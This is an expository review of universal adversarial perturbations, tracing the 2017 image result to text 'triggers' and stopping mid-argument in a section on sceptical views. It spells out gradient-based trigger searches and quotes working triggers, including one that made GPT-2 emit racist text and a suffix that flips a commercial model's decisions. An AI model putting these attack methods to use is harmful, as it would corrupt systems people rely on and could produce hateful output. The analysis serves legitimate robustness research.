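# Universal adversarial perturbations for text models: whether one exists and what finding one would take

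## What a universal perturbation is, and the result for images

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a machine-learning model give a different answer when applied to most inputs of a kind. The idea comes from research on image recognition. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph changes the label that a neural network gives it. Someone can compute the pattern once and add it to photographs taken later.

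It is much less settled whether text models have an equivalent. Some researchers think they do, and that it consists of short phrases that can be attached to any passage. Others think text leaves no room for one, because it is made of separate words, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's shade can. Still others think that only a rule for editing, not a fixed string, carries over from passage to passage. All three groups judge text against the image result, so the details of that result matter.

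### Classifiers, adversarial examples and tokens

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has about 150,000 of these numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training divides the space into regions, and the classifier gives every point in a region the same label. The surface where two regions meet is called the decision boundary.

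An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that it crosses a classifier's decision boundary, with a change so slight that a person doesn't notice it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues proposed the first method for making them in 2013, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021). Each alteration is computed for one input, so an attacker who wants to fool the classifier on a second photograph has to run the computation again. With a universal perturbation, the attacker only has to add the same perturbation to the second photograph.

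Unlike an image model, a text model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that defines a point in a continuous space. The model therefore works with numbers, as an image model does, but only a few points in that space correspond to anything a person could type. Adding 3 to a pixel value normally gives another pixel value, whereas adding a small vector to the embedding of "film" nearly always gives a point that matches no token. Passages also vary in length, while photographs can all be cropped to the same size.

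### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write $\mu$ for the distribution of natural images and $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. A vector $v$ counts as universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition caps the size of $v$ at $\xi$. The second requires a fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when $v$ is added, of at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, $v$ has to change the labels of at least four images in five. "Universal" here therefore means most inputs, not all.

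The subscript $p$ shows how size is measured, and the 2017 paper uses two measures. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which the researchers capped at 10. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the vector (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which they capped at 2,000. The average test image has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so either cap limits the perturbation to about 4% of the image's size.

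The cap on the perturbation's size keeps the original content visible. Without it the problem would be trivial, since one could paste the same picture over every input and get the same label each time.

### How the algorithm builds the vector

The procedure needs a set $X$ of sample images and access to the classifier.

1. Start with $v = 0$, a blank pattern.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ from $X$, add the current $v$, and look at the label. If the label has already changed, move on to the next image.
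3. If it has not, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that carries $x_i + v$ over the decision boundary. Formally, this is the shortest $r$ for which $\hat{k}(x_i+v+r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$.
4. Add the push to $v$. If the total now exceeds $\xi$, shrink it back to the nearest vector of permitted size.
5. After a full pass through $X$, measure the fooling rate on $X$. Stop if it has reached $1-\delta$, and otherwise make another pass.

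Step 3 is an ordinary attack on a single image. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so the researchers used their earlier method, DeepFool, which finds an approximate answer by stepping towards the nearest boundary. For the $\ell_\infty$ cap, step 4 shrinks the perturbation by clipping it, so any pixel change above 10 becomes 10 and any below −10 becomes −10. Clipping can undo part of what step 3 added, and a change that helps fool one image can stop the perturbation from fooling another, so one pass is rarely enough.

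The loop stops at the first universal vector that is good enough, which need not be the smallest possible. The vector it finds depends on the order of the images. Five different shufflings of $X$ gave five different patterns for the same network. The patterns look alike, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they point in nearly perpendicular directions. A single network can therefore be vulnerable to many universal perturbations.

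### What the vectors did

The tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each vector from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 images of the standard validation set, which were held out, meaning they played no part in finding the vector. With a maximum pixel change of 10, the fooling rate on the held-out images ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The rates on the training images were within two percentage points of these, so the vectors relied on something common to photographs in general rather than just fitting the sample. Under the $\ell_2$ cap, the held-out rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%.

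The researchers also tested each vector on the networks it was not built for. Transfer is the effect of a perturbation on a model, dataset or task it was not made for. The table gives each vector's fooling rate, in per cent, on its own network and on the other five.

| Network used to build the vector | On that network | Average on the other five | Best transfer | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
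| VGG-F | 93.7 | 50.4 | 71.8 (CaffeNet) | 42.1 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 49.9 | 74.0 (VGG-F) | 39.9 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 (GoogLeNet) | 45.5 (VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 42.9 | 46.2 (VGG-F) | 39.2 (VGG-16) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 (VGG-19) | 55.8 (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 61.3 | 73.5 (VGG-16) | 53.6 (GoogLeNet) |

A vector fools the network it was computed for on 84% of images on average. It fools other networks on about 52% on average, with a low of 39.2%. Vectors transfer best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. All six networks were trained on the same photographs. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, objected that the 2017 tests therefore fell short of a true attack on an unknown model, since an outsider would not normally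 have the training data.

Universal perturbations fool networks far more often than random noise of the same size. Mopuri and colleagues added random noise with the same maximum change of 10 and fooled the six networks on only 8.4% to 12.9% of images. Under the $\ell_2$ cap, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled CaffeNet on about 10% of images with random vectors and 85% with the universal one. Their 2017 conference poster compares other vectors of equal length, including adversarial perturbations made for a single image and the sum of many such perturbations. None had a fooling rate above 45%. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, which the researchers attribute to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images.

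Finding an effective universal perturbation takes very few images. A vector computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

The obvious defence is to train the network on perturbed images. The team made ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with probability one half. They then tested the retrained network against a newly computed perturbation, which is the right test because an attacker would also compute a new one. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. It rose to 80.0% after a second round and was 79% after a third, according to the poster. In their survey, Zhang, Benz and colleagues give a plausible reason for the limited improvement, which is that the network learned to resist a fixed set of perturbations while the attacker could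 find new ones. Later defences update the perturbation and the network together.

### What later image work added

Newer methods fool more images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 design of 10,000 images for building the vector and 50,000 for testing it, with essentially the same cap on pixel change. Its method slightly adjusts the network and the images while optimising the vector, so that the vector does not depend on the quirks of either. Its fooling rates on five networks ranged from 92.9% to 98.4% and averaged 95.9%, compared with a published average of 82.5% for the 2017 algorithm on the corresponding networks. When the same team ran the 2017 algorithm, they got lower rates than the 2017 paper reports, for example 57.4% instead of 84.0% on ResNet-152. The original rates may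 therefore be somewhat hard to reproduce, but this matters little because stronger methods now exceed them by a wide margin.

More surprisingly, a universal perturbation can be found without photographs. Mopuri and colleagues searched for a pattern that, when fed to the network alone, makes the units in every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. When the pattern is added to a real picture, this "over-firing" swamps the features the network extracts from it. Fooling rates ran from about 30% on ResNet-152 to 86% on VGG-F. Adding just the mean and range of ordinary pixel values to the search raised those rates to about 37% and 92%. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the survey, used artificial jigsaw-like images in place of photographs. It averaged 84.1% on five networks, slightly better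 than the 2017 algorithm with real data. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) used pieces cropped from the half-finished perturbation as training pictures and averaged 89.95%.

An attacker may not need to optimise anything. In the jigsaw paper, adding the same plain checkerboard to every image left eight networks with an average accuracy of 25.3%. The permitted change was a tenth of the full brightness range, about two and a half times the 2017 cap, so the two results are not directly comparable. An attacker can also optimise without gradients, the derivatives that show an ordinary optimiser how to adjust the perturbation. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) did this for ImageNet classifiers with evolutionary search, which breeds and selects candidate perturbations.

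Universal perturbations now also transfer more widely. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) worked on CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions and that supply the visual part of many chat systems. They optimised one perturbation against a changing selection from up to 64 CLIP image encoders. It transferred to new samples from the same dataset, to other datasets, to other models and to other tasks, disrupting classification, image retrieval, captioning and question answering about pictures.

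*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested a tighter constraint on attacks against detectors of AI-generated images, in which the perturbation could occupy only a band at the edge of the picture. One fixed perturbation still made the detector accept about 35% of fake images as real, though perturbations tailored to each image fooled it more often.

### Fooling rate, accuracy and success on one class

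Papers on image models mostly report fooling rates. Other work reports the drop in accuracy, or the attack's success rate on inputs of one class. These numbers can differ widely for the same perturbation.

The fooling rate compares the model's answer after the change with its answer before. The correct answer does not enter into it, a point that Mopuri and colleagues make explicitly. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that go from right to wrong, $b$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

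$$\text{fooling rate} = a+b+c, \qquad \text{fall in accuracy} = a-b$$

For example, a model might get 90 of 100 inputs right. A perturbation then changes 60 of the 100 labels: 55 right answers become wrong, 2 wrong ones become right, and 3 wrong ones change to a different wrong answer. The fooling rate is 60%, while accuracy falls by 53 points, from 90% to 37%. A fall in accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the fooling rate. Working out the fall in accuracy from the fooling rate is harder, because one has to know how many of the changed labels were right to begin with. In the 2017 figures, the fooling rate for VGG-19 is 77.8%, but a standard VGG-19 is right on only about 70% of ImageNet validation images, so the changed labels must include a fair number that were already wrong.

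Success on one class is a narrower measure still. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025), a paper on optimisation, defines a universal perturbation as one shared by a collection of inputs of a single class, and looks for separate perturbations for images labelled 1, 4 and 9. Other attacks aim at one target label. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measure the success of these attacks by the share of inputs that end up with the target label, excluding inputs whose correct label was already the target, and report accuracy separately. On a ResNet50 network with 73% accuracy, their targeted perturbations had a success rate of 71.4% and cut accuracy to 13.4%. After the defence that the paper proposes, the success rate was 0.2%, but the perturbations still lowered accuracy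 from about 71% on clean images to 61.7%.

The measures can differ widely when a perturbation sends every input to one label. Suppose the test set has equally many inputs from each class and the model was equally accurate on every class before the perturbation. With four classes, only the inputs that belong to the favoured class are now classified correctly, so accuracy is 25%. The model loses its correct answers in the other three classes, which were 75% of the total. With $k$ classes, accuracy is $1/k$ and the share of correct answers lost is $1 - 1/k$.

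| Number of classes | Accuracy left | Most correct answers a one-label perturbation can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In every row, the perturbation succeeds on 100% of inputs from classes other than the favoured one. So an attack on a two-class sentiment model that turns every positive review negative, and leaves negative reviews as they were, could be reported as 100% success, a 50% fooling rate or a loss of half the correct answers. To push the fooling rate above 50% on such a model, a fixed change would have to turn positive into negative and also negative into positive, which would be difficult for one vector or phrase to do.

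Image perturbations come close to the one-label case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their vector for GoogLeNet sent most classes to a handful of dominant labels, though nothing in the algorithm required this. In the jigsaw paper, a perturbation for VGG-16 fooled 97.4% of validation images, and 90.1% of all images were classified as "brain coral". Under random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels, only 50 of the 50,000 images received that label. A perturbation that sends nearly every image to one label can reach a fooling rate of almost 100% on ImageNet because there are a thousand classes. In a two-class text model, the same behaviour would give a rate about half as high.

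The researchers built five perturbations for VGG-16, and these mostly failed on the same images. Each failed on between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 images, and any two shared more than 1,000 of these failures, compared with fewer than 40 expected by chance. The images they failed on tended to contain strong edges or repeating patterns.

The image result is striking because one fixed change has several properties at once. The change is small, at about 4% of the size of the image. People barely notice it, if at all, although the 2017 evidence for this is a set of example pictures, not a test with viewers. It is therefore label-preserving, meaning that a careful human would still give the original answer. It works on most inputs, including unseen ones, and partly works on other models. Random noise of the same strength is also fixed, small and hard to see, but it fools the model on about one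 image in ten. An ordinary adversarial example is also small and hard to see, but it is made for a single image.

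## The view that they already exist for text, as short added phrases

On one view, two teams settled the question in 2019. Working in parallel, each found short strings of words that make a text model give wrong answers on most of the passages they are attached to. One team included Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, two of the researchers behind the image result. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019), they say they "show the existence of such universal perturbations for text classification tasks". The other team, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), calls its strings triggers and describes them as "a new form of universal adversarial perturbation". A trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens added to every input to change the model's answer.

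Others soon adopted this reading. In a 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues listed both papers among universal attacks and called their methods successful. In *MINIMAL* (2021), Singla, Parekh and colleagues treated the existence of triggers as established and worked on finding them with less data.

### Inserting words instead of adding numbers

A number can't be added to a word as it can to a pixel, so this view treats extra words typed in front of a passage as the equivalent for text. Words can be inserted into a passage of any length, and every original word stays in place. Swapping words is less suitable because a fixed swap can only be made in passages that contain the word being replaced. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, rule out word replacement for universal attacks because the attack has to be the same for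 every input.

Behjati and colleagues write the passage as $x = x_1 \ldots x_n$ and the added words as $w = w_1 \ldots w_m$. Inserting $w$ after the $k$-th word gives

$$x' = w \oplus_k x = x_1 \ldots x_k\; w_1 \ldots w_m\; x_{k+1} \ldots x_n$$

With $k = 0$, the words go at the front. The number of words, $m$, does the job that the cap $\xi$ did for images. The aim is then to find

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X)}\big[\text{loss}(l, f(x'))\big]$$

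Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's output and $l$ is the correct label. The loss is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Averaging it over many inputs pushes the search towards words that work on all of them. To get one particular wrong label $l'$, an attacker instead minimises the average loss for $l'$.

### Gradient steps and projection

The gradient of the loss gives the direction to move a word's embedding to make the loss rise. The resulting point rarely matches an actual word, so Behjati and colleagues then project it, replacing it with a nearby vocabulary token.

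1. Start with $m$ random words.
2. Take an input, insert the words, and run the classifier.
3. For each inserted word, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding and take a step along it.
4. Replace each moved point with the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest to it in direction (the measure is cosine similarity).
5. Carry the new words over to the next input.

This closely follows the image algorithm, except that the search snaps to a word where the image version shrinks the vector.

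The team tested the method on LSTMs, a standard choice for text in the 2010s. These networks read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. The team tried a plain LSTM, a bidirectional one, which also reads the text backwards, and one that averages its outputs over all the words. The main dataset was AG News, in which each article belongs to one of four categories: World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

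| Words added | Plain LSTM, front | Plain LSTM, middle | Plain LSTM, end | Averaging LSTM, front | Bidirectional LSTM, front | Bidirectional LSTM, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 28.5 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 25.8 | 29.0 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 |

The paper's abstract reports that a single word lowers accuracy from 93% to 50%, but this holds only for the plain LSTM with the word at the front. In the other settings, one word lowers accuracy by 1 to 11 points. Three words at the front are enough to severely reduce accuracy for all three architectures, and five are enough in every position the team tried.

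Accuracy stops falling at 25% because by then the classifier labels nearly everything Sci/Tech, which is correct for one of the four equal-sized classes. The word that halved the plain LSTM's accuracy was "abandonware", and the researchers suspect that technical words work well because they rarely appear in the other three categories. Other target labels are harder to force; with Sports as the target, accuracy was still 69.2% after three added words and 38.0% after ten.

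Random words reduce accuracy far less. Adding five words drawn at random from the vocabulary lowers it by about 5%, so the effect depends on which words are added and not just on having extra words at the front. This test corresponds to the random-noise test for images.

The team also tested the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, here sorted into five grades from very negative to very positive. They report that accuracy fell from 91.6% to 44.6% with one added word and to 21.1% with five. Models of that time usually got only about half of the five-grade labels right, so the starting figure is odd and the news result is safer to rely on.

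### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Wallace and colleagues minimise the average loss for a chosen wrong label, as in the targeted version above, but they search differently. They build on *HotFlip* (2017), a method for altering a single input by using gradients to estimate the effect of each possible change. For position $i$ in the trigger, with current embedding $e_i$, they look for

$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; (e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

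$V$ is the set of embeddings in the vocabulary, and $\nabla_{e_i} L$ is the gradient of the loss averaged over a batch of inputs. The expression is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if $e'$ replaced $e_i$, assuming the gradient stays constant between them. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per token, which for these models is less computation than running the model once.

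The full search goes as follows.

1. Fix the length of the trigger and fill it with a bland token such as "the".
2. Attach it to a batch of inputs and compute the average gradient at each position.
3. At the leftmost position, use the formula to shortlist the best candidates, typically 20 to 40.
4. Run the model with each candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss on the batch.
5. Do the same at the next position, and repeat the whole process on new batches until the trigger settles.

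In step 4, the search can also keep and extend several partial triggers instead of one, which is called beam search. This helps when words only work in combination. The researchers found that it improved the attacks on classification only slightly but improved those on reading comprehension a lot.

To illustrate one replacement, suppose the vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional embeddings, and the trigger is the single word "the", whose embedding is (2, 1). The inputs are positive reviews and the target label is "negative". The average loss is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% for "negative", and the average gradient is (0.4, −0.1).

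| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| film | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.5 |
| harbour | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 |
| zoning | (−2, 2) | (−4, 1) | −1.6 − 0.1 = −1.7 |

The formula gives "zoning" the lowest estimated loss, 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6. But "zoning" is far from "the", and the loss won't keep falling at a constant rate over that distance, so the search runs the model on both promising candidates. If the measured loss is 1.9 with "zoning" and 1.5 with "harbour", the search picks "harbour", and the probability of "negative" rises to about 22%.

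Projection works less well in the same situation. A step of size 1 against the gradient leads from (2, 1) to (1.6, 1.1), where the nearest word is still "the", so nothing changes. A step of size 5 leads to (0, 1.5), where the nearest word is "harbour". The method can therefore stall if the step is too short, and it can only select words near the end of the step.

Wallace and colleagues also tried projection and found that the linear estimate converged faster. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) later measured the difference in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searching for three-word triggers that turn positive film reviews negative. Accuracy on the positive reviews started at 91.0% and fell to 68.0% with projection and 8.6% with the linear estimate. Sampling triggers at random and keeping the most successful one reduced it to 11.3%, which suggests that the success comes mostly from testing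 candidates on the model and rather little from the gradient. All three searches could use openly negative words such as "lifeless", which makes the task much easier. With one-word triggers for the inference task described below, the three methods performed about equally well.

### Sentiment and inference

For their own sentiment test, Wallace and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They removed words on a standard list of sentiment words from the vocabulary so the search couldn't simply return "awful". They found triggers on development data and measured their effect on a held-out test set.

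The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed at the front. For negative reviews the trigger was "comedy comedy blutarsky", and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. For a second classifier, which used ELMo, a system that builds each word's embedding from its characters and its context, the researchers optimised a single made-up word of four characters. It reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

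These figures are for one class at a time. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of every review would probably change only about a third of all labels, since the model already labels most negative reviews as negative. That is well short of "most inputs". Defenders can fairly answer that an attacker usually wants one particular error, and that with two classes, no perturbation that pushes every input towards the same label can do much better.

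The inference results don't need this defence. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers added one word to the start of the hypothesis in pairs from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. They searched for the word using two models together, ESIM and a decomposable attention model (DA), and held out a third, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after they added "nobody".

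| Model | Part of the search | Entailment pairs | Neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | Yes | 89.49 → 0.03 | 84.62 → 0.53 |
| DA | Yes | 89.46 → 0.15 | 79.71 → 8.45 |
| DA with ELMo | No | 90.88 → 0.50 | 83.04 → 13.61 |

The same word works on both classes because it pushes the model towards "contradiction" in each. DA called 99.43% of the entailment pairs contradictions. A rough calculation, which the paper does not make, gives "nobody" a fooling rate of at least 58% on ESIM and 53% on each of the other two models, even if no label changed among the contradiction pairs. The calculation relies on the three classes being about equally common in SNLI, and it uses the fall in accuracy within a class as a lower bound on the share of its labels that changed. So one fixed word changes the answer on most inputs, including on a model that played no part in finding it. As a result about models,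 this is as strong as many of the image results, but it does not show whether the original answer is still correct after someone adds "nobody".

The attack failed in the opposite direction. For contradiction pairs, the five best words reduced accuracy by an average of 8 points on ESIM, 18 on DA and 19 on the held-out model. The researchers suspect that these models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed word can't create that overlap.

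### Reading comprehension

A reading-comprehension model receives a question and a paragraph and picks out a span of the paragraph as its answer. An attacker can choose in advance which wrong answer the model should give. Wallace and colleagues wrote a target answer into the trigger, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and used a search to choose the words around it. They then put the whole trigger in front of every paragraph. They counted the attack as a success only if the model returned exactly the target answer.

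They searched on BiDAF, a simple model of the time, using 2,000 examples from the training data of SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They then used SQuAD's development set to test on BiDAF and three other models: QANet, with a different architecture, and two variants of BiDAF that represent words differently. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Question type | Questions | BiDAF, target answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet, full trigger | BiDAF with ELMo, full trigger | BiDAF with characters, full trigger |
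|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

On BiDAF, the words surrounding the target answer matter, most of all for "why" questions. The evidence that the triggers transfer to other models is weaker than it looks in the table, because the target answer alone fools those models too. For "when" questions, the surrounding words add very little. QANet returns the target date 20.8% of the time with the full trigger and 19.2% with the date alone, and the ELMo variant returns it 31.4% and 26.5% of the time, respectively. The surrounding words do more in other cases, for example raising the attack's success rate on "why" questions from 12.9% to 49.7% for the ELMo variant.

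Searching on two copies of BiDAF at once made some triggers transfer much better. Success on "where" questions rose from 5.9% to 30.7% for the ELMo variant, though a few other figures fell. The 72% success rate on "why" questions given in the abstract is a worse guide to transfer than the 49.7%. It was measured on the ELMo variant with a shortened trigger, which the researchers chose by deleting words and querying that same model to see which version did best.

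The words around the target answer can be reused with a different answer. When the researchers replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the "where" trigger alone, success on BiDAF rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. The surrounding words mostly exploit a tendency to match answers to question types. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question. Word order also matters, though more for some triggers than others. Shuffling the words around the target reduced the average success of one "where" trigger from 42.9% to 34.8%, and of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%.

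Each of these triggers succeeds on fewer than half of the questions for the model it was made for, but success here means making the model give one exact answer, which is harder than just changing its answer. A fooling rate would count a change to any other answer, so it would be at least as high unless the model was already giving the target answer to some questions.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked text generation. A trigger of six sub-word tokens made the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. It did the same in 58 of 100 samples from a version about three times as large, which had not been used to find the trigger.

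### Fewer data and more natural phrases

Singla and colleagues later found triggers without the real examples that the 2019 attacks needed. They start from a string such as "the the the" and change its words until the model is confident that it belongs to a given class. They then run the Wallace search on a few hundred such strings in place of real text. On a sentiment LSTM, the resulting trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger found with real data, although both triggers contained "useless". On entailment pairs, the data-free search again produced "nobody". The image researchers had also found universal perturbations without photographs. Both results suggest that the weakness is in the trained model and does not depend on the sample used to find it.

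Song and colleagues addressed a different complaint, that triggers are gibberish and easy to spot. They searched over the inputs of a text generator, so every candidate was something the generator would write. One of their triggers, "combined energy efficiency", reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%. Natural phrasing made the triggers less effective. With eight words, their best trigger for negative reviews left 8.55% accuracy, compared with 2.85% for the Wallace method. People shown reviews with a trigger attached rated the text natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for untouched reviews.

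### Do the triggers work on transformers?

Nearly all the results so far come from LSTMs and other models that were common in 2019 and are now obsolete. Current language models are transformers, which rely on self-attention, in which the model computes its representation of each token by weighing all the tokens in the input.

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, repeated the sentiment attack on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 92.4% to 10% with a five-token trigger and to 1.6% with ten tokens. On positive reviews it fell from 89.2% to 2.4% with five tokens and to 0.4% with ten. These falls are larger than those Wallace and colleagues got with three words on their LSTM. Subhash and colleagues describe the experiment in a single paragraph and don't print the triggers, so readers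 can't check whether they contain sentiment words.

Other results on transformers are less dramatic. Song and colleagues took triggers made for an LSTM and tested them on a classifier built on BERT, the larger transformer DistilBERT is derived from. Accuracy dropped by 51 points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones. Singla and colleagues attacked ALBERT, another relative of BERT, on deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. In the text they report falls of more than 70% for both classes, but the table in the same paper shows accuracy going from 95% to 45% for one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other.

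*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is the most systematic comparison of architectures. It covers three kinds of classifier: an LSTM, a model with one layer of self-attention, and a convolutional network, which scans the text with small filters that respond to runs of a few words. Each kind came in four versions. One learned its embeddings from the task's training data, and the others used ready-made embeddings from GloVe, FastText or BERT, kept fixed during training. The researchers attacked every model with the Wallace search, adding three words and excluding sentiment words in the sentiment tasks. The table gives the percentage of inputs from other classes that the model switched to the target label.

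| Dataset and target label | Classifier | Learned embeddings | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | Convolutional | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| | LSTM | 53 | 43 | 85 | 43 |
| | Self-attention | 43 | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Yelp reviews, negative | Convolutional | 100 | 91 | 100 | 24 |
| | LSTM | 55 | 81 | 58 | 16 |
| | Self-attention | 15 | 97 | 98 | 10 |
| AG News, Business | Convolutional | 100 | 88 | 100 | 4 |
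| | LSTM | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| | Self-attention | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are the most vulnerable and self-attention models the most robust. The first claim is well supported, since without BERT embeddings the attack succeeded on at least 88% of inputs for every convolutional model. Their design probably contributes, because each filter passes on only its strongest response anywhere in the text, and a well-chosen phrase can produce that response regardless of the other words.

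Self-attention models resisted well when they learned their own embeddings, but with GloVe or FastText they failed on 97% to 100% of reviews in both sentiment datasets. The pretrained embeddings seem to make the models more vulnerable, and triggers also tended to transfer best between models with the same embeddings. The figures for AG News may be low partly because the target was Business. Behjati and colleagues had found Sci/Tech a much easier target.

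BERT embeddings protected every kind of classifier to some extent, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of DistilBERT. But DistilBERT faced five or ten added tokens instead of three, and perhaps no ban on sentiment words. I would give the most weight to Li and colleagues' results because they report their constraints, but they tested a small classifier on top of fixed BERT embeddings, not a transformer trained end to end for the task.

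Whether a trigger works also depends on how the model was adapted to its task. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers on a pre-trained language model and found that they misled models later adapted to other tasks with prompts, but not conventionally fine-tuned models. Triggers still exist for newer systems. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) report that one short suffix per dataset flips a commercial decision model's output on 43% of unseen documents, while a neutral note flips none.

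## The view that discrete text has no equivalent

Some researchers accept that triggers work but deny that text has a universal perturbation like the one for images. They argue that a trigger is a different sort of change. An image perturbation alters the whole photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, while a trigger leaves the passage unchanged and puts complete, readable words next to it. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) write in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that because text is discrete, it is "impossible to directly learn universal text perturbations" the way one learns them for images.

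Their own attack illustrates the difference, since it makes a small addition to images but replaces words in captions. It targets models that match pictures with captions. For the pictures, they compute one faint pattern and add it to every image. For the captions, they look for a word that disrupts the model in any caption. They hide each word of each training caption in turn, measure how far the model's representation moves, and keep the most influential words as candidates. They then substitute the candidates into other captions and choose the ones with the largest total effect. The finished attack replaces one word in every new caption.

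### The image definition, condition by condition

Triggers can meet the "most inputs" part of the 2017 definition, at least on some models. The sceptics' case rests on everything else.

Adding a perturbation, as in $x+v$, has no clear meaning for tokens, because a token's number in the vocabulary is only a label. Adding 3 to it gives an unrelated token. An image attacker can also halve a pattern to get a weaker version of it, but the word "nobody" has no half-strength version.

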